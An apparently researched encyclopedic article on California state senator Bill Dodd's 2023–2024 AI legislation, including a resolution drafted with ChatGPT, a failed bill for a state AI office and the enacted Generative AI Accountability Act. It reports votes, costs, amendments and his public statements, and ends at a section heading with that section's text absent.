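# Bill Dodd's public statements on generative AI in California government, 2023–2024

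## Who Bill Dodd is, and the AI resolution his office drafted with ChatGPT

Bill Dodd is a Democratic politician from Napa, California, who represented the 3rd district in the California State Senate from December 2016 to December 2024. He ran a Culligan Water company before entering politics, then spent 14 years as a Napa County supervisor and one term in the State Assembly, according to Chico State's *5 Questions With Senator and Alumnus Bill Dodd*. He was a registered Republican until 2013. His Senate district covered all of Napa and Solano counties and parts of four others, including wine country, farmland and cities such as Vallejo. Term limits prevented him from running again, according to KQED's *State Senate, District 3*, a guide to the race for his seat. In his last years in office he chaired the Senate Governmental Organization Committee, and Ballotpedia's *Bill Dodd* lists him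 in that post from the 2019–2020 session. As chair, he opened a joint hearing in February 2024 on how the public sector should adopt AI.

Dodd's public statements on AI date from 2023 and 2024, and most accompany legislation. He wrote three measures: SCR 17, a 2023 resolution; SB 313, a 2023 bill for a state Office of Artificial Intelligence; and SB 896, the Generative AI Accountability Act of 2024. Press releases and author's statements accompanied them. An author's statement is the sponsoring legislator's case for a measure, which committee staff print in their analyses. Dodd's statements also appear in a podcast interview, the California State Senate Democratic Caucus' *Senator Bill Dodd, on Artificial Intelligence*, and in a transcript of the February hearing, CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024).

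Dodd appears to have published no signed opinion article on AI, though he wrote one, *My New Year's Resolution*, that argued for keeping food waste out of landfills. The lack of an article on AI matters a little, because press releases and author's statements are prepared texts, and news stories based on them tend to mix the senator's words with his staff's. Government Technology's *State Legislature Adopts Resolution on AI ... Drafted by AI*, for example, quotes Dodd's press secretary, Paul Payne, at greater length than Dodd.

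### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

Generative AI produces new text, images, audio or video resembling its training data. ChatGPT, the chatbot OpenAI released in November 2022, generates text. In Spectrum News' *Lieu's ChatGPT resolution seeks better understanding of AI* (2023), David Broniatowski, a researcher at George Washington University, compared it to predictive text on a smartphone, since it draws on text from the internet to predict what should follow a user's prompt. It can produce a false sentence as fluently as a true one, and Broniatowski said it "doesn't have the ability to tell the difference".

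Dodd's office drafted his first AI measure with ChatGPT, but the resolution was about "automated systems" rather than generative AI specifically. It endorsed the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a guide to such systems that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued in October 2022. The term covers software that makes or aids decisions, or otherwise interacts with people, but the Blueprint applies only where such software could affect people's rights, opportunities or access to critical services.

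The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SCR 17 (Dodd)* (2023), a staff analysis for members about to vote on the resolution, discusses some borderline cases for the Blueprint. Staff wrote that the Blueprint doesn't cover Netflix's recommendation algorithm because nobody's rights depend on it. They wrote that it does cover ChatGPT when it is used to help a doctor make a diagnosis, but not when it is used to help write a press release or a homework essay. By that reasoning, the Blueprint also wouldn't cover ChatGPT drafting a resolution for a senator.

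The Blueprint has five principles, which the White House illustrated with real cases:

- Safe and effective systems. Developers should test a system before release, monitor it afterwards and be willing to withdraw it. Hundreds of hospitals installed a model for predicting sepsis; an independent study found that it performed worse than its designer had claimed and wore staff down with false alarms.
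- Algorithmic discrimination protections. Designers should check for unjustified differences in how a system treats people of different race, sex, age, disability and so on, and correct them. One algorithm for finding patients with high medical needs gave Black patients lower scores than white patients who had similar numbers of chronic conditions.
- Data privacy. Systems should collect only the data they strictly need, and people should have a say in its use. The Assembly analysis has no specific case of harm here, but the White House's *Data Privacy*, a companion page, has several. In one, a department store inferred from consumer data that a teenage girl was pregnant and sent baby-related advertisements to her house, which revealed the pregnancy to her father.
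- Notice and explanation. People should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them. Officials opened a child welfare investigation of a parent on the strength of an algorithm, without ever telling the parent that they were collecting data for a risk assessment.
- Human alternatives, consideration and fallback. People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put an error right. A hospital's software confused a patient's medication history with her dog's. She tracked down the explanation, but doctors were afraid to override the system and she went without pain relief.

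Assembly staff thought the last of the five principles might be the most controversial. Agencies and companies automate largely to save money, and offering a human option reduces those savings.

The Blueprint was never law, and it carries a disclaimer that it is non-binding and is not U.S. government policy. It has also had no White House backing since January 2025, when President Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* (2025) judged that documents such as the Blueprint were "likely no longer operative". The White House took the Blueprint off its website the same day, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* (2025). A copy remains in the Biden archive, marked as historical material. The administration does not seem to have formally withdrawn the Blueprint,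 and had little need to because it was non-binding.

Federal policy has since moved towards limiting what states do. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) outlines the White House's March 2026 framework, which includes a heading on preempting "Cumbersome State AI Laws", meaning that federal law would override them. In 2023, the Assembly's staff had assured members that endorsing a federal document would not weaken California's freedom to write its own rules, because the document had no legal force and so could not preempt them.

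### What SCR 17 did

SCR 17 is a concurrent resolution, which both houses of the Legislature adopt to express a position and which creates no legal duties. Dodd introduced it on 30 January 2023. LegiScan's *CA SCR17* (2023) records a Senate vote of 33–0 on 17 February, with seven senators not voting, and a 9–0 vote in the Assembly committee on 27 June. The full Assembly adopted the resolution on 14 August. Sixty-one Democrats and four Republicans sponsored it. The only group to register a position was the Santa Monica Democratic Club, which called it "a good first step" and said specific safeguards were still needed.

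Dodd's office told the Assembly committee that in January 2023 staff gave ChatGPT a one-sentence instruction that began "Draft a California Senate Concurrent Resolution". They asked for a text reaffirming the state's commitment to President Biden's vision and to the five principles. They then supplied the text of the White House web page that summarizes the Blueprint. ChatGPT therefore had to condense that page and put the result into legislative form, which required no knowledge of AI policy.

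The finished text, the California Legislature's *Senate Concurrent Resolution No. 17* (2023), follows the White House page closely:

| White House summary | SCR 17 |
|---|---|
| Patient-care systems "have proven unsafe, ineffective, or biased" | "unsafe, ineffective, or biased systems in health care" |
| "Unchecked social media data collection" | "unchecked data collection that threatens privacy and opportunities" |
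| "technology that helps farmers grow food more efficiently" | "increasing efficiency in agriculture" |
| "data is helping to revolutionize global industries" | "revolutionizing industries through data analysis" |

Four "whereas" clauses set out the dangers, the benefits, Biden's commitment to civil rights and the existence of the Blueprint. In the first of three "resolved" clauses, the Legislature affirms its commitment to Biden's vision for safe AI and to the five principles, which it names without explaining. In the second, it commits itself to "examining and implementing these principles in its legislation and policies" on automated systems. In the third, it directs the Secretary of the Senate to send copies to the author.

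Only that last clause gives anyone a definite task. The commitment to implement the principles has no deadline or funding, names no agency, and leaves later legislators free to ignore it. The resolution doesn't mention chatbots, synthetic images or any other form of generative AI. The press release announcing its adoption, which Contra Costa News published as *Legislature Adopts Sen. Dodd's Groundbreaking AI Resolution* (2023), made the stronger claim that the principles "will guide the design, use, and deployment of automated systems in California". Government Technology attributes that wording to Payne, not to Dodd. The resolution itself shows only that legislators said they would try to implement the principles.

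Dodd argued for the measure in his author's statement, saying that AI could "transform every aspect of our society" and giving personalized health care and safer, more efficient transportation as examples. He also cited bias and risks to data privacy and cybersecurity, which he wanted to address "in a thoughtful and deliberate manner". Transportation and cybersecurity do not appear in the text that ChatGPT produced, which gives farming and data analysis as examples of benefits. Dodd named no company or product and proposed no specific rule.

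When the resolution was adopted, Dodd called it a significant step towards putting California "at the forefront of responsible AI deployment and use" and thanked colleagues for their bipartisan support. He also said the principles would "help protect the rights of the public while leveraging the benefits of AI". The resolution's fourth "whereas" clause ends with nearly the same words. They do not appear in the White House summary, so they came from ChatGPT unless Dodd's staff edited the draft.

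### Whether it was the first

The press release described SCR 17 as "the nation's first artificial intelligence-drafted resolution". Local News Matters (2023), citing Dodd's office, reported that it was the first such resolution in the United States. In that form the claim is wrong, because another such resolution came four days earlier.

On 26 January 2023 Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles County, introduced a resolution in the U.S. House of Representatives that ChatGPT had written. The prompt, published in his office's *Rep Lieu Introduces First Federal Legislation Ever Written by Artificial Intelligence* (2023), included the line "You are Congressman Ted Lieu" and asked for a comprehensive resolution expressing general support for Congress to focus on AI. Lieu supplied no source document, and the resolution is correspondingly vague, with nothing as specific as the five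 principles. It is 168 words long, according to Roll Call's *Democratic House members use ChatGPT to write resolution and speech* (2023), and calls for AI to be safe, ethical and respectful of rights and privacy, and for its benefits to reach people widely.

LegiScan's *US HR66* (2023) shows no action on Lieu's resolution after its referral to the House science committee. Dodd's claim therefore holds if "first" means the first that a legislature adopted, which is how Government Technology phrased it in its subheading. State legislators elsewhere were already using ChatGPT to draft legislation in early 2023. LexisNexis (2023) reported in March that the Massachusetts senator Barry Finegold had introduced a bill described in its title as drafted with the help of ChatGPT. That was a bill to regulate companies, not a resolution, so it does not affect Dodd's claim.

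Even the narrower claim can cover only resolutions whose use of AI was disclosed. In October 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, passed an ordinance to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. Its sponsor revealed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written all of it, as Jeantet and Savarese reported in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance that was secretly written by ChatGPT*. An American legislature could also have adopted a chatbot-drafted resolution before August 2023 without anyone knowing, so SCR 17 is best described as the first known to have been announced.

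The local press did not take the milestone very seriously. "Add lawmakers to the list of workers whose jobs could be threatened", wrote Carruthers, in *A.I.rony*, a short piece for the *Pacific Sun*. Carruthers reassured fellow wordsmiths that the resolution "isn't a literary masterpiece", and presumed that Dodd's office had checked its spelling and facts before sending it out. (The article has a slip of its own: it dates the Blueprint to 2023.)

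### The same task with newer chatbots

Before the June vote, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated the drafting task because the result "may be of historical interest". By then ChatGPT ran on GPT-4, a newer model than the GPT-3.5 used for Dodd's text, and Google had released a competitor, Bard. The committee's analysis includes a draft from each chatbot.

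ChatGPT's new draft had seven numbered sections. It listed all five principles under their correct names and, unlike SCR 17, explained each in a sentence or two. On data privacy, for instance, it called for collecting as little data as possible and building in protections from the start, both of which are in the White House summary. It went somewhat further than the resolution the Legislature adopted by encouraging private companies and local governments to follow the principles as well.

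Bard's draft looked just as official, with "whereas" clauses in the right places and the correct title of the White House paper. It also attributed five principles to the Office of Science and Technology Policy: human-centered design, transparency, accountability, fairness and safety. Only three of these roughly match principles in the Blueprint: safety, fairness (for discrimination) and transparency (for notice and explanation). The draft omitted data privacy and the right to a human alternative, the principle the staff had singled out as most likely to cause a fight. A legislature that adopted Bard's version would have endorsed a list of principles wrongly attributed to the White House.

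One attempt with each chatbot is too little to rank them, and the staff did not record whether they gave Bard the full text of the web page or only the link, which its draft reproduces. If Bard failed to read the link, that would explain much of its mistake, because a program predicting what such a resolution usually contains would be expected to list generic AI virtues. The staff printed the draft without pointing out the mistake, and a committee member would have had to compare Bard's list with the real one, a few pages earlier in the same analysis, to notice it.

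## The 2023 bill for a state Office of Artificial Intelligence

Dodd introduced SB 313 on 6 February 2023, a week after the resolution that his office had drafted with ChatGPT. The resolution endorsed the Blueprint's principles in general terms, while SB 313 would have made parts of them law for California's state agencies. The bill's only coauthor was another Democrat, Senator Hurtado.

The first version's only operative provision created an Office of Artificial Intelligence inside the California Department of Technology, which sets information technology policy for the rest of state government. Dodd told *The Press Democrat* that day that the bill's language was still evolving and that he planned to require notice when people were dealing with AI-driven government communications. GovTech republished the article as *Bill Would Align State With Federal AI Principles, Create New Office*. An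 amendment on 10 April added the notice requirement and named the bill the California AI-ware Act.

### What the bill required

The amended text, in LegiScan's *Senate Bill No. 313* (2023), has three working provisions:

- The office would have had the "power and authority necessary to guide" state agencies' design, use or deployment of automated systems. The goal was for those systems to comply with privacy and civil liberties law, minimize bias and promote equitable outcomes.
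- An agency using generative AI to communicate directly with a person, online or by telephone, would have had to identify the AI clearly and conspicuously.
- The same agency would have had to post instructions on its website, or a link to them, explaining when and how the person could reach a human employee.

The bill doesn't specify the office's powers or define "automated system". It has no clause on inspecting a system, ordering an agency to withdraw one or penalizing an agency that ignored the office. Staff of the Governmental Organization Committee, whose analysis is in CalMatters' *SB 313* (2023), expected the office to serve as "a regulatory body". But a week later, Senate Judiciary Committee staff called the bill "a modest approach" in *SB 313 (Dodd)* (2023).

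The Department of Technology's cost estimate supports the modest reading of the bill. The department expected to fill four positions at first, at a cost of $1.6 million, and eight from the second year on, at $2.2 million a year. Eight people could have written standards and advised agencies, but they could hardly have supervised every automated system in state government.

Committee staff matched the provisions to the Blueprint, though each provision covers only part of its principle:

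| Provision | Blueprint principle | What the bill left out |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Artificial Intelligence | Algorithmic discrimination protections; data privacy | Any specific test for bias or limit on data collection |
| Identifying the AI | Notice and explanation | An explanation of how a system contributed to a decision |
| Instructions for reaching an employee | Human alternatives, consideration and fallback | A right to opt out of the AI |

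The bill has no separate provision for the remaining principle, safe and effective systems. The office might have issued guidance on testing, but the bill did not require it to.

The Judiciary Committee's digest overstates the requirement in the last row of the table. It describes a duty to give people "an option to speak with a natural person", but the bill requires only instructions on when and how to do so. An agency that answered its phones only two mornings a week could have complied by posting those hours. The Governmental Organization staff more carefully wrote that people could seek human help "when available".

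### A question to a benefits chatbot

The same staff named the Department of Motor Vehicles and the Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, as places where AI could answer routine questions. Suppose a resident asks a generative chatbot on the Employment Development Department's website why her payment is late, and it replies that she failed to send in a form.

Without the bill, the department could leave her to guess whether an employee or a program wrote that reply. According to the bill's digest, existing law required agencies to display a notice when they collected personal information online, but that notice was about data. She might reasonably treat the reply as the department's decision, and if the chatbot had invented the missing form, she could lose weeks over it.

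Under the bill, the agency would have had to tell the user in the chat window that she was talking to an AI, and explain on its website how to reach an employee. This would have given her a reason to check the answer and a way to do it. The bill would not have made the answer more accurate or entitled her to an explanation of the delay.

If the payment was late because a separate program had scored her claim as likely fraud, neither the disclosure duty nor the duty to post instructions would apply to that program, because it produces a score and never communicates with her. Staff had warned that errors or bias in an eligibility system could deprive people of important benefits in this way. Only the office could have dealt with the problem, under the vaguest provision in the bill.

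### Speed limits, seatbelts and airbags

In his press release on the bill's introduction, which MeriTalk quoted, Dodd acknowledged that AI had benefits but argued that "it can't be trusted to regulate itself". He said any new industry needs safeguards "as the risks emerge" and cited the auto industry: "Over the years we've adopted speed limits, seatbelts, and airbags." AI oversight now had to catch up, he said, through "proactive, thoughtful policy". Almost the same words appear as his author's statement in the Judiciary Committee's analysis. The Governmental Organization Committee's version replaces "industry" with "technology" and "consumer protections" with "protections for people", which suits a bill about government services better.

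Dodd's press releases did not always contain his own words. He told *The Press Democrat* that an AI model had generated the one for his January resolution: "It even had my own quotes that I never said." There is better evidence that the car comparison was his own, because he also made it aloud. In CalMatters' transcript of the Governmental Organization Committee's hearing on 11 April, he mentions speed limits, seatbelts and airbags and repeats that AI can't be trusted to regulate itself. A week later, Senator Josh Becker presented the bill to the Judiciary Committee on Dodd's behalf. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2023), Becker used much of the same speech but omitted the cars, so that committee received the comparison only in writing.

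The comparison describes SB 313 poorly. Speed limits bind drivers, and seatbelt and airbag rules bind manufacturers, but SB 313 would have bound only state agencies, as a legal note co-written by Kozol pointed out soon after the bill's introduction. A safety policy for the state's own cars would be a closer match. Whether "it" in Dodd's sentence means AI systems or the AI industry, the companies would have continued to regulate themselves. California might have influenced them through its purchases, but the bill had no purchasing rules.

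As an example of harm, Dodd asked in the *Press Democrat* interview whether AI that decides on mortgages and credit cards was following "the same laws that protect people of color". Private lenders make most of those decisions, and SB 313 would not have applied to them either. Dodd seems to have been aware of this, since he hoped that notice from state government would be a first step and said the private sector needed more of that kind of transparency.

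A label on a chatbot helps only people who notice it and act on it, whereas an airbag protects even a passenger who has never thought about airbags. The bill also set no penalty for an agency that failed to label its chatbot, while police can fine a driver for speeding.

Dodd called for adding safeguards as risks emerge, but also for "proactive" policy, which comes before the harm. Car safety rules fit the first approach because they followed years of road deaths. Each approach fits a different part of the bill. An office to oversee automated decisions would have responded to an existing problem, since biased decisions were already on record in 2023. Judiciary staff cited ProPublica's 2016 study of risk scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, which found that Black defendants were 77 percent more likely to be rated at higher risk of committing a future violent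 crime. The disclosure rule for agency chatbots was the proactive part, since staff wrote mostly about what AI could do in future and cited no case of a Californian misled by a chatbot.

Both staff analyses also discussed mass job losses and the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Dodd's statements on SB 313 mention none of this, and the bill did not address it.

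### Two unanimous votes and a hold

Dodd chaired the Governmental Organization Committee, so its Republican vice chair, Scott Wilk, took over while Dodd presented the bill. Dodd had brought no witnesses, but Ethan Rarick, the executive director of the Little Hoover Commission, spoke in support. The commission is a state body that recommends improvements to California's government. Rarick said it had studied AI for 11 months and concluded in 2018 that California was falling behind other states and countries that had strategic plans. It had recommended a special adviser to write such a plan and to oversee the safe and transparent use of AI in state government.

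No lawmaker questioned the substance of the bill. Wilk told the committee, evidently as a joke, that ChatGPT had advised him to vote no and had threatened to kill him when he asked what would happen if he voted yes. He said he would vote yes "because I think we need to rein it in now".

The committee approved the bill 12–0 on 11 April. The Judiciary Committee approved it 11–0 on 18 April, with votes from nine Democrats and two Republicans, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 313* (2023). The Little Hoover Commission was the only organization to register a position, and nobody registered opposition. The Judiciary Committee's analysis, however, lists no known support.

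Unlike those two policy committees, the Senate Appropriations Committee reviews bills for their cost. On 1 May it placed SB 313 on its suspense file, a list of bills that would cost money and that the committee decides on together. It held the bill on 18 May, so the full Senate did not vote on it. The bill formally died on 1 February 2024, when it went back to the Secretary of the Senate under the Legislature's joint rules.

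The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2023) records the hold but gives no reason. A later background paper from Dodd's Senate Governmental Organization Committee lists the bill only as held on the suspense file. The cost estimate is an obvious possible reason, but neither document connects it to the decision. Bills can also be held for other reasons. CalMatters (2023) described the suspense file as a convenient way to kill bills, especially controversial ones, "often without a recorded vote or explanation".

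The outcome was not unusual. The Senate committee held 70 of the 416 bills on its file that day, or 17 percent, according to Micheli's *A Closer Look at the Appropriations Committees’ Suspense File Outcomes* (2023). The held bills included at least two others by Dodd, one on measuring stream flows and one on wildfire planning. The committee passed several of his other bills, including one on social media on state-owned devices.

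### The 2019 bills

Legislators had tried to give the state some central capacity on AI before. Judiciary staff listed five bills from 2019:

| Bill and author | What it would have done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AB 976 (Chau) | Set up a commission to gather ideas on using AI in state services | Died in Appropriations |
| AB 459 (Kiley) | Had that commission recommend minimum standards for the state's use of AI | Died in Appropriations |
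| AB 1576 (Calderon) | Set up a working group on the use of AI by California businesses | Died in Appropriations |
| SB 348 (Chang) | Required a strategic plan for using AI to improve state services | Died in Appropriations |
| AB 594 (Salas) | Allowed the Department of Technology to designate an AI adviser, and required it to adopt guidelines for agencies by 2021 | Vetoed by Governor Newsom |

SB 313 was more ambitious than any of the 2019 bills, most of which would have produced advice. Dodd proposed a permanent office and put duties directly on agencies. The closest predecessor, AB 594, would have placed the work in the same department but with a single designated position. Newsom vetoed AB 594, saying the state didn't need legislation to examine AI's effects on work and the economy. But according to the staff summary, the bill was about the government's own use of AI, so his stated reason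 leaves largely open whether agencies needed common rules.

Counting SB 313, five of these six bills died in an Appropriations committee. That share is far above the 17 percent that the Senate committee held in May 2023, but six bills are a small sample, and staff had chosen the earlier five as examples of failed attempts. The Legislature did adopt two resolutions endorsing AI principles, neither of which required the state to hire anyone. In 2018 it adopted Kiley's ACR 215, which endorsed the Asilomar Principles, 23 aspirations for AI that researchers and others had agreed on at a conference in California. It adopted Dodd's SCR 17 three months after the hold on SB 313.

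### The October 2023 podcast

Dodd continued to speak about AI after the bill stalled. On 26 October 2023, the California State Senate Democratic Caucus released a 40-minute interview with him on its podcast, *Then There's California*, in an episode whose title includes the quotation "It's not just the future, it's the present..." According to the caucus's summary, Dodd discussed California's leading role in encouraging AI innovation and creativity while "prioritizing individual privacy and 1st amendment rights". SB 313 also repeatedly refers to privacy, but it mentions "civil liberties" only in general and never mentions free speech. The summary is in the caucus's words and doesn't detail what Dodd said about either right.

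## The Generative AI Accountability Act of 2024

On 6 September 2023, while SB 313 was stalled, Governor Gavin Newsom signed Executive Order N-12-23, which set out how California agencies should study, buy and use generative AI. Dodd's next bill, SB 896, would originally have written most of that order into law, but legislators removed much of that material before Newsom signed the bill a year later. The law's main new rule, which Dodd had first proposed in SB 313, requires agencies to tell people when they are communicating with AI.

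### Executive Order N-12-23

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), a staff analysis of SB 896, summarizes the order. Its main instructions to agencies were to:

- report on the most beneficial uses of generative AI in state government, and on their risks
- analyze the threats that generative AI could pose to California's energy infrastructure
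- issue guidelines for buying and using it, building on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and on a federal risk management framework
- issue guidelines for judging how a tool might affect vulnerable communities
- set up test environments for pilot projects
- train state employees to use approved tools

The staff wrote that the order "seeks to increase the use of GenAI by the state", so it both promoted the technology and guarded against its risks.

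Agencies had done much of this work before SB 896 reached its first vote. They published their first report in November 2023. In it, they identified six ways the state could use generative AI and raised concerns ranging from misinformation campaigns to the creation of biochemical or nuclear weapons, according to StateScoop's *California ‘AI Accountability Act’ would watch state government, urge private regulations*. By February 2024 they had five pilot projects under way. CalMatters' *SB 896* (2024), which collects the bill's texts and analyses, lists one on tax advice, two on traffic congestion and fatal accidents, one on helping people understand public benefits and one on inspecting health care facilities.

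Purchasing guidelines followed in March. CalMatters (2024) reported that they required every agency to assess a generative AI tool's risks before using it, send contracts to the Department of Technology for review before signing them, and name an employee to monitor the agency's tools.

The main argument for a statute was that it would last longer, since a new governor can withdraw an executive order unilaterally but needs the Legislature to repeal a statute. Payne, Dodd's press secretary, told StateScoop that the order "was a good framework" and that the bill "adds specificity and makes it all state law".

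### The votes and the cost

Dodd introduced SB 896 on 3 January 2024 and had four coauthors by April, one of them a Republican. Plural Policy's *SB 896* (2024) records no votes against it at any stage. The bill passed Dodd's own Governmental Organization Committee 14–0 on 9 April, the Judiciary Committee 11–0 on 16 April, the Senate Appropriations Committee 7–0 on 16 May and the full Senate 38–0 on 24 May. In the Assembly, the privacy committee approved it 11–0 on 2 July, the Appropriations Committee 11–0 on 15 August and the full house 76–0 on 26 August. The Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 39–0 on 28 August. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, and it became Chapter 928 of the 2024 statutes. Two advocacy groups, Oakland Privacy and Secure Justice, supported it, and no organization registered opposition.

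Both Appropriations committees placed SB 896 on their suspense files, the stage at which SB 313 had died. The July version was also much more expensive than SB 313. The Department of Technology expected to spend about $2.7 million in the first year and $3.9 million each year after that, and the Office of Data and Innovation wanted another $1.74 million a year for ten employees. The Air Resources Board expected compliance to cost it about $2.5 million a year. Assembly Appropriations staff thought the total across state government might reach tens of millions of dollars a year or more.

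When Dodd introduced the bill, Government Technology's *California State Senator Introduces AI Accountability Act* put the state's budget shortfall at an estimated $68 billion. The Assembly Appropriations Committee took the bill off its suspense file only with amendments, which Senate staff later said had "significantly narrowed the bill". No analysis gives cost as the reason, but it is the most likely one, since the amendments were made in Appropriations and removed most of the work for which agencies had estimated costs.

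### What survived

The table compares the January, 3 July and enacted versions of the bill. The enacted text is in *California SB 896 Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

| Duty | January | July | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits-and-risks report | Three agencies write and update it | California Privacy Protection Agency joins them | Survived: Department of Technology updates the report "as needed" |
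| Infrastructure risk analysis | Energy, as often as officials think appropriate | Energy, every two years | Survived: all critical infrastructure, "as appropriate" |
| Procurement guidelines | Required | Required | Cut |
| Inventory of high-risk uses of generative AI | Due within 60 days of a request | Same | Cut |
| Pilot projects | Test environments; agencies consider projects by a date left blank | Test environments that also measure job displacement | Cut |
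| Staff training | Required | Required, and must cover privacy risks | Cut |
| Disclosure, with a human contact | Online and by telephone | Separate rules for each medium | Survived, for "government services and benefits" |
| Risk check on automated decision systems | Required before adoption | Absent | Absent |

The four duties that the Assembly cut came from Newsom's executive order, so agencies still had to carry them out. But without a statute requiring the guidelines, pilots and training, a successor could drop them without asking the Legislature after Newsom's final term ends in January 2027.

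Assembly staff had noted that the July version went beyond the order in two significant ways, by giving the Privacy Protection Agency a role and by requiring disclosure. The August amendments removed the agency's role, which left disclosure as SB 896's main addition to existing policy, along with a yearly summary of the infrastructure analysis for the Legislature.

The provision in the last row of the table may be the most serious loss. The bill defines an automated decision system as one that produces a score, classification or recommendation that assists or replaces a human decision. The April text, in LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024), still required agencies to evaluate every such system before adopting it. A high-risk system, such as one affecting access to housing, health care or credit, would also have needed testing, continuous monitoring and the approval of the agency's director or a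 delegate. The provision would have covered the program that scores unemployment claims for fraud, which SB 313's disclosure rule could not cover.

The 4 June version of the bill no longer contained the provision, and its title now included the word "Generative". The Senate Appropriations Committee had amended the bill on 16 May, and Dodd amended it himself on 4 June. Oakland Privacy welcomed the narrower focus on generative AI. But existing harms such as biased risk scores come mostly from older kinds of software, which the enacted law does not require any agency to test.

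The law still requires every agency to consider where generative AI could make its work more efficient, effective, accessible and equitable. Agency lawyers must consider how the technology affects the rules their agencies administer.

### Letters, chatbots, calls and video

Under the enacted law, an agency that uses generative AI to communicate directly with a person about government services and benefits must include a disclaimer that AI generated the communication. Its placement depends on the medium:

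- Letters, emails and other occasional messages need a prominent disclaimer at the start.
- Chatbots and other continuous online exchanges must display it prominently throughout.
- Audio communications, including telephone calls, need a spoken disclaimer at the start and again at the end.
- Videos must display it prominently throughout.

Each communication must also explain how to contact a human employee, or link to a website that does.

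The Act requires a state agency's chatbot to display a label identifying it as AI for the whole conversation. On AI phone calls, the resident must hear the disclaimer twice, which helps if they missed the first few seconds. SB 313 had required only that agencies identify the AI clearly and conspicuously, so the Act leaves much less to an agency's judgment. Most of the improvement came from the Assembly privacy committee, which modeled its wording on another 2024 bill, AB 3030.

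The August amendments weakened the rule in two ways. They limited it to "government services and benefits", which might exclude, for example, an agency's emails to job applicants. They also required only "information" on how to reach an employee, instead of "clear instructions". Like SB 313, the act gives residents no right to have a person handle their cases.

The law doesn't specify whether the label is required when an employee edits and sends a draft written by a chatbot. An agency could argue that the employee is the one communicating and leave off the label. The law also doesn't set a penalty or assign anyone to check compliance.

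### What Dodd said about the bill

Dodd's press statements on SB 896 changed very little over nine months. When the bill was introduced, he said everyone recognized AI's "tremendous capability" to improve "our lives and the functioning of government", and he named its downsides as "the threat to consumer privacy, transparency and fairness". He listed the same benefits and risks after the April committee vote, in a statement printed in NorthBay biz's *Sen. Bill Dodd’s AI Accountability Act Bill moves forward*. His July statement, in the Times-Herald's *Dodd’s GenAI Accountability Act Bill Clears Hurdle* (2024), repeats the April one word for word.

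His author's statements are a little more specific:

| Statement | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|
| Press statements, January to September | Better lives and better government | Threats to consumer privacy, transparency and fairness |
| Main author's statement, April to August | More efficient and effective state operations; leadership in innovation | None by name; it asks for fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability |
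| Author's statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee, April | Better services; more people using government programs | Human biases that AI reflects and amplifies |

Dodd opens his main author's statement by saying that California "must commit to harnessing the transformative power of AI and GenAI". He puts adoption first and treats the safeguards as conditions on it, which fits a law that directs every agency to look for uses. In his statement to the Judiciary Committee, he says AI could "act as a mirror" of human bias. None of these texts repeats his 2023 line that AI can't be trusted to regulate itself.

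In a release from his office on the signing, published as Carmichael Times' *Governor Signs Sen. Dodd's Generative AI Accountability Act* (2024), Dodd called the law "a big step" towards identifying problems and "developing appropriate guidelines", although the Assembly had removed the duties to develop guidelines six weeks earlier. In the same release, Brian Hofer, the executive director of Secure Justice, praised the bill for "addressing procurement, use, and training", though the training requirement had also been removed.

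The bill never put any duty on private companies. The January text said that state leadership "should encourage the private sector to adopt these practices and safeguards", and Payne told StateScoop that this was a recommendation and that the bill mandated nothing. The April press release described an intent "that the private sector adheres to these rights and safeguards", which sounds closer to an obligation, but Payne's description was accurate. The August amendments deleted even the recommendation. The enacted law says only that state agencies should use their existing authority to protect consumers from fraud, discrimination and other risks of generative AI.

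### Critical infrastructure

SB 896 also addresses a much larger danger than any Dodd mentioned in these statements. The January and July versions both required an analysis of the threats generative AI posed to energy infrastructure, including threats that "could lead to mass casualty events and environmental emergencies". Senate staff used the same phrase to summarize what Newsom's executive order already required, and the bill evidently took it from the order.

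Dodd never mentions infrastructure, power systems or mass casualties in his press statements or author's statements. The release on the signing discusses infrastructure only where it quotes Newsom. Dodd may have raised the subject in a hearing. Based on his prepared statements, though, the clause shows that he was willing to put the governor's concern into law, and it would be a mistake to cite it as his own warning about AI catastrophe.

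The August amendments extended the analysis from energy to all critical infrastructure and dropped the reference to environmental emergencies. They also replaced the two-year schedule with "as appropriate". The Office of Emergency Services must give its analysis to the governor and a "high-level summary" to the Legislature every year. It is unclear what the summary would contain if the office decides that no new analysis is appropriate.

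Some of the work began before the bill became law. In *SB 896 Signing Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the office had been working with "frontier model companies", the developers of the most capable general-purpose AI models, to analyze risks to energy infrastructure. It had also brought power providers together to share threats and security strategies. The message, reproduced in the California Air Resources Board's *Senate Bill 896 (Dodd, Bill), Generative Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act (Chaptered)* (2024), directed the office to assess water infrastructure in the coming year and communications shortly afterwards. It is unclear whether either assessment took place. The executive order provided for a classified briefing to the governor, so the public might learn little even from a thorough assessment.

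### After the signing

The disclosure rule soon became part of the state's administrative policy. The California Department of Technology's *Technology Letter 25-01* (2025), on generative AI policies, cites the executive order, SB 896, and the section containing the rule. The State of California's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Policy* cites the same section and covers all generative AI that a state entity buys or develops. It generally binds contractors as well as employees.

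These documents contain instructions for agencies, but they can't show whether residents see the labels. The rule may also change. A bill, AB 2412, would rewrite the conditions for the disclaimer (CalMatters, 2026). A committee canceled the bill's hearing in June 2026 at the request of the bill's author, and SB 896's version of the rule was still in force then.

### The AB 302 inventory

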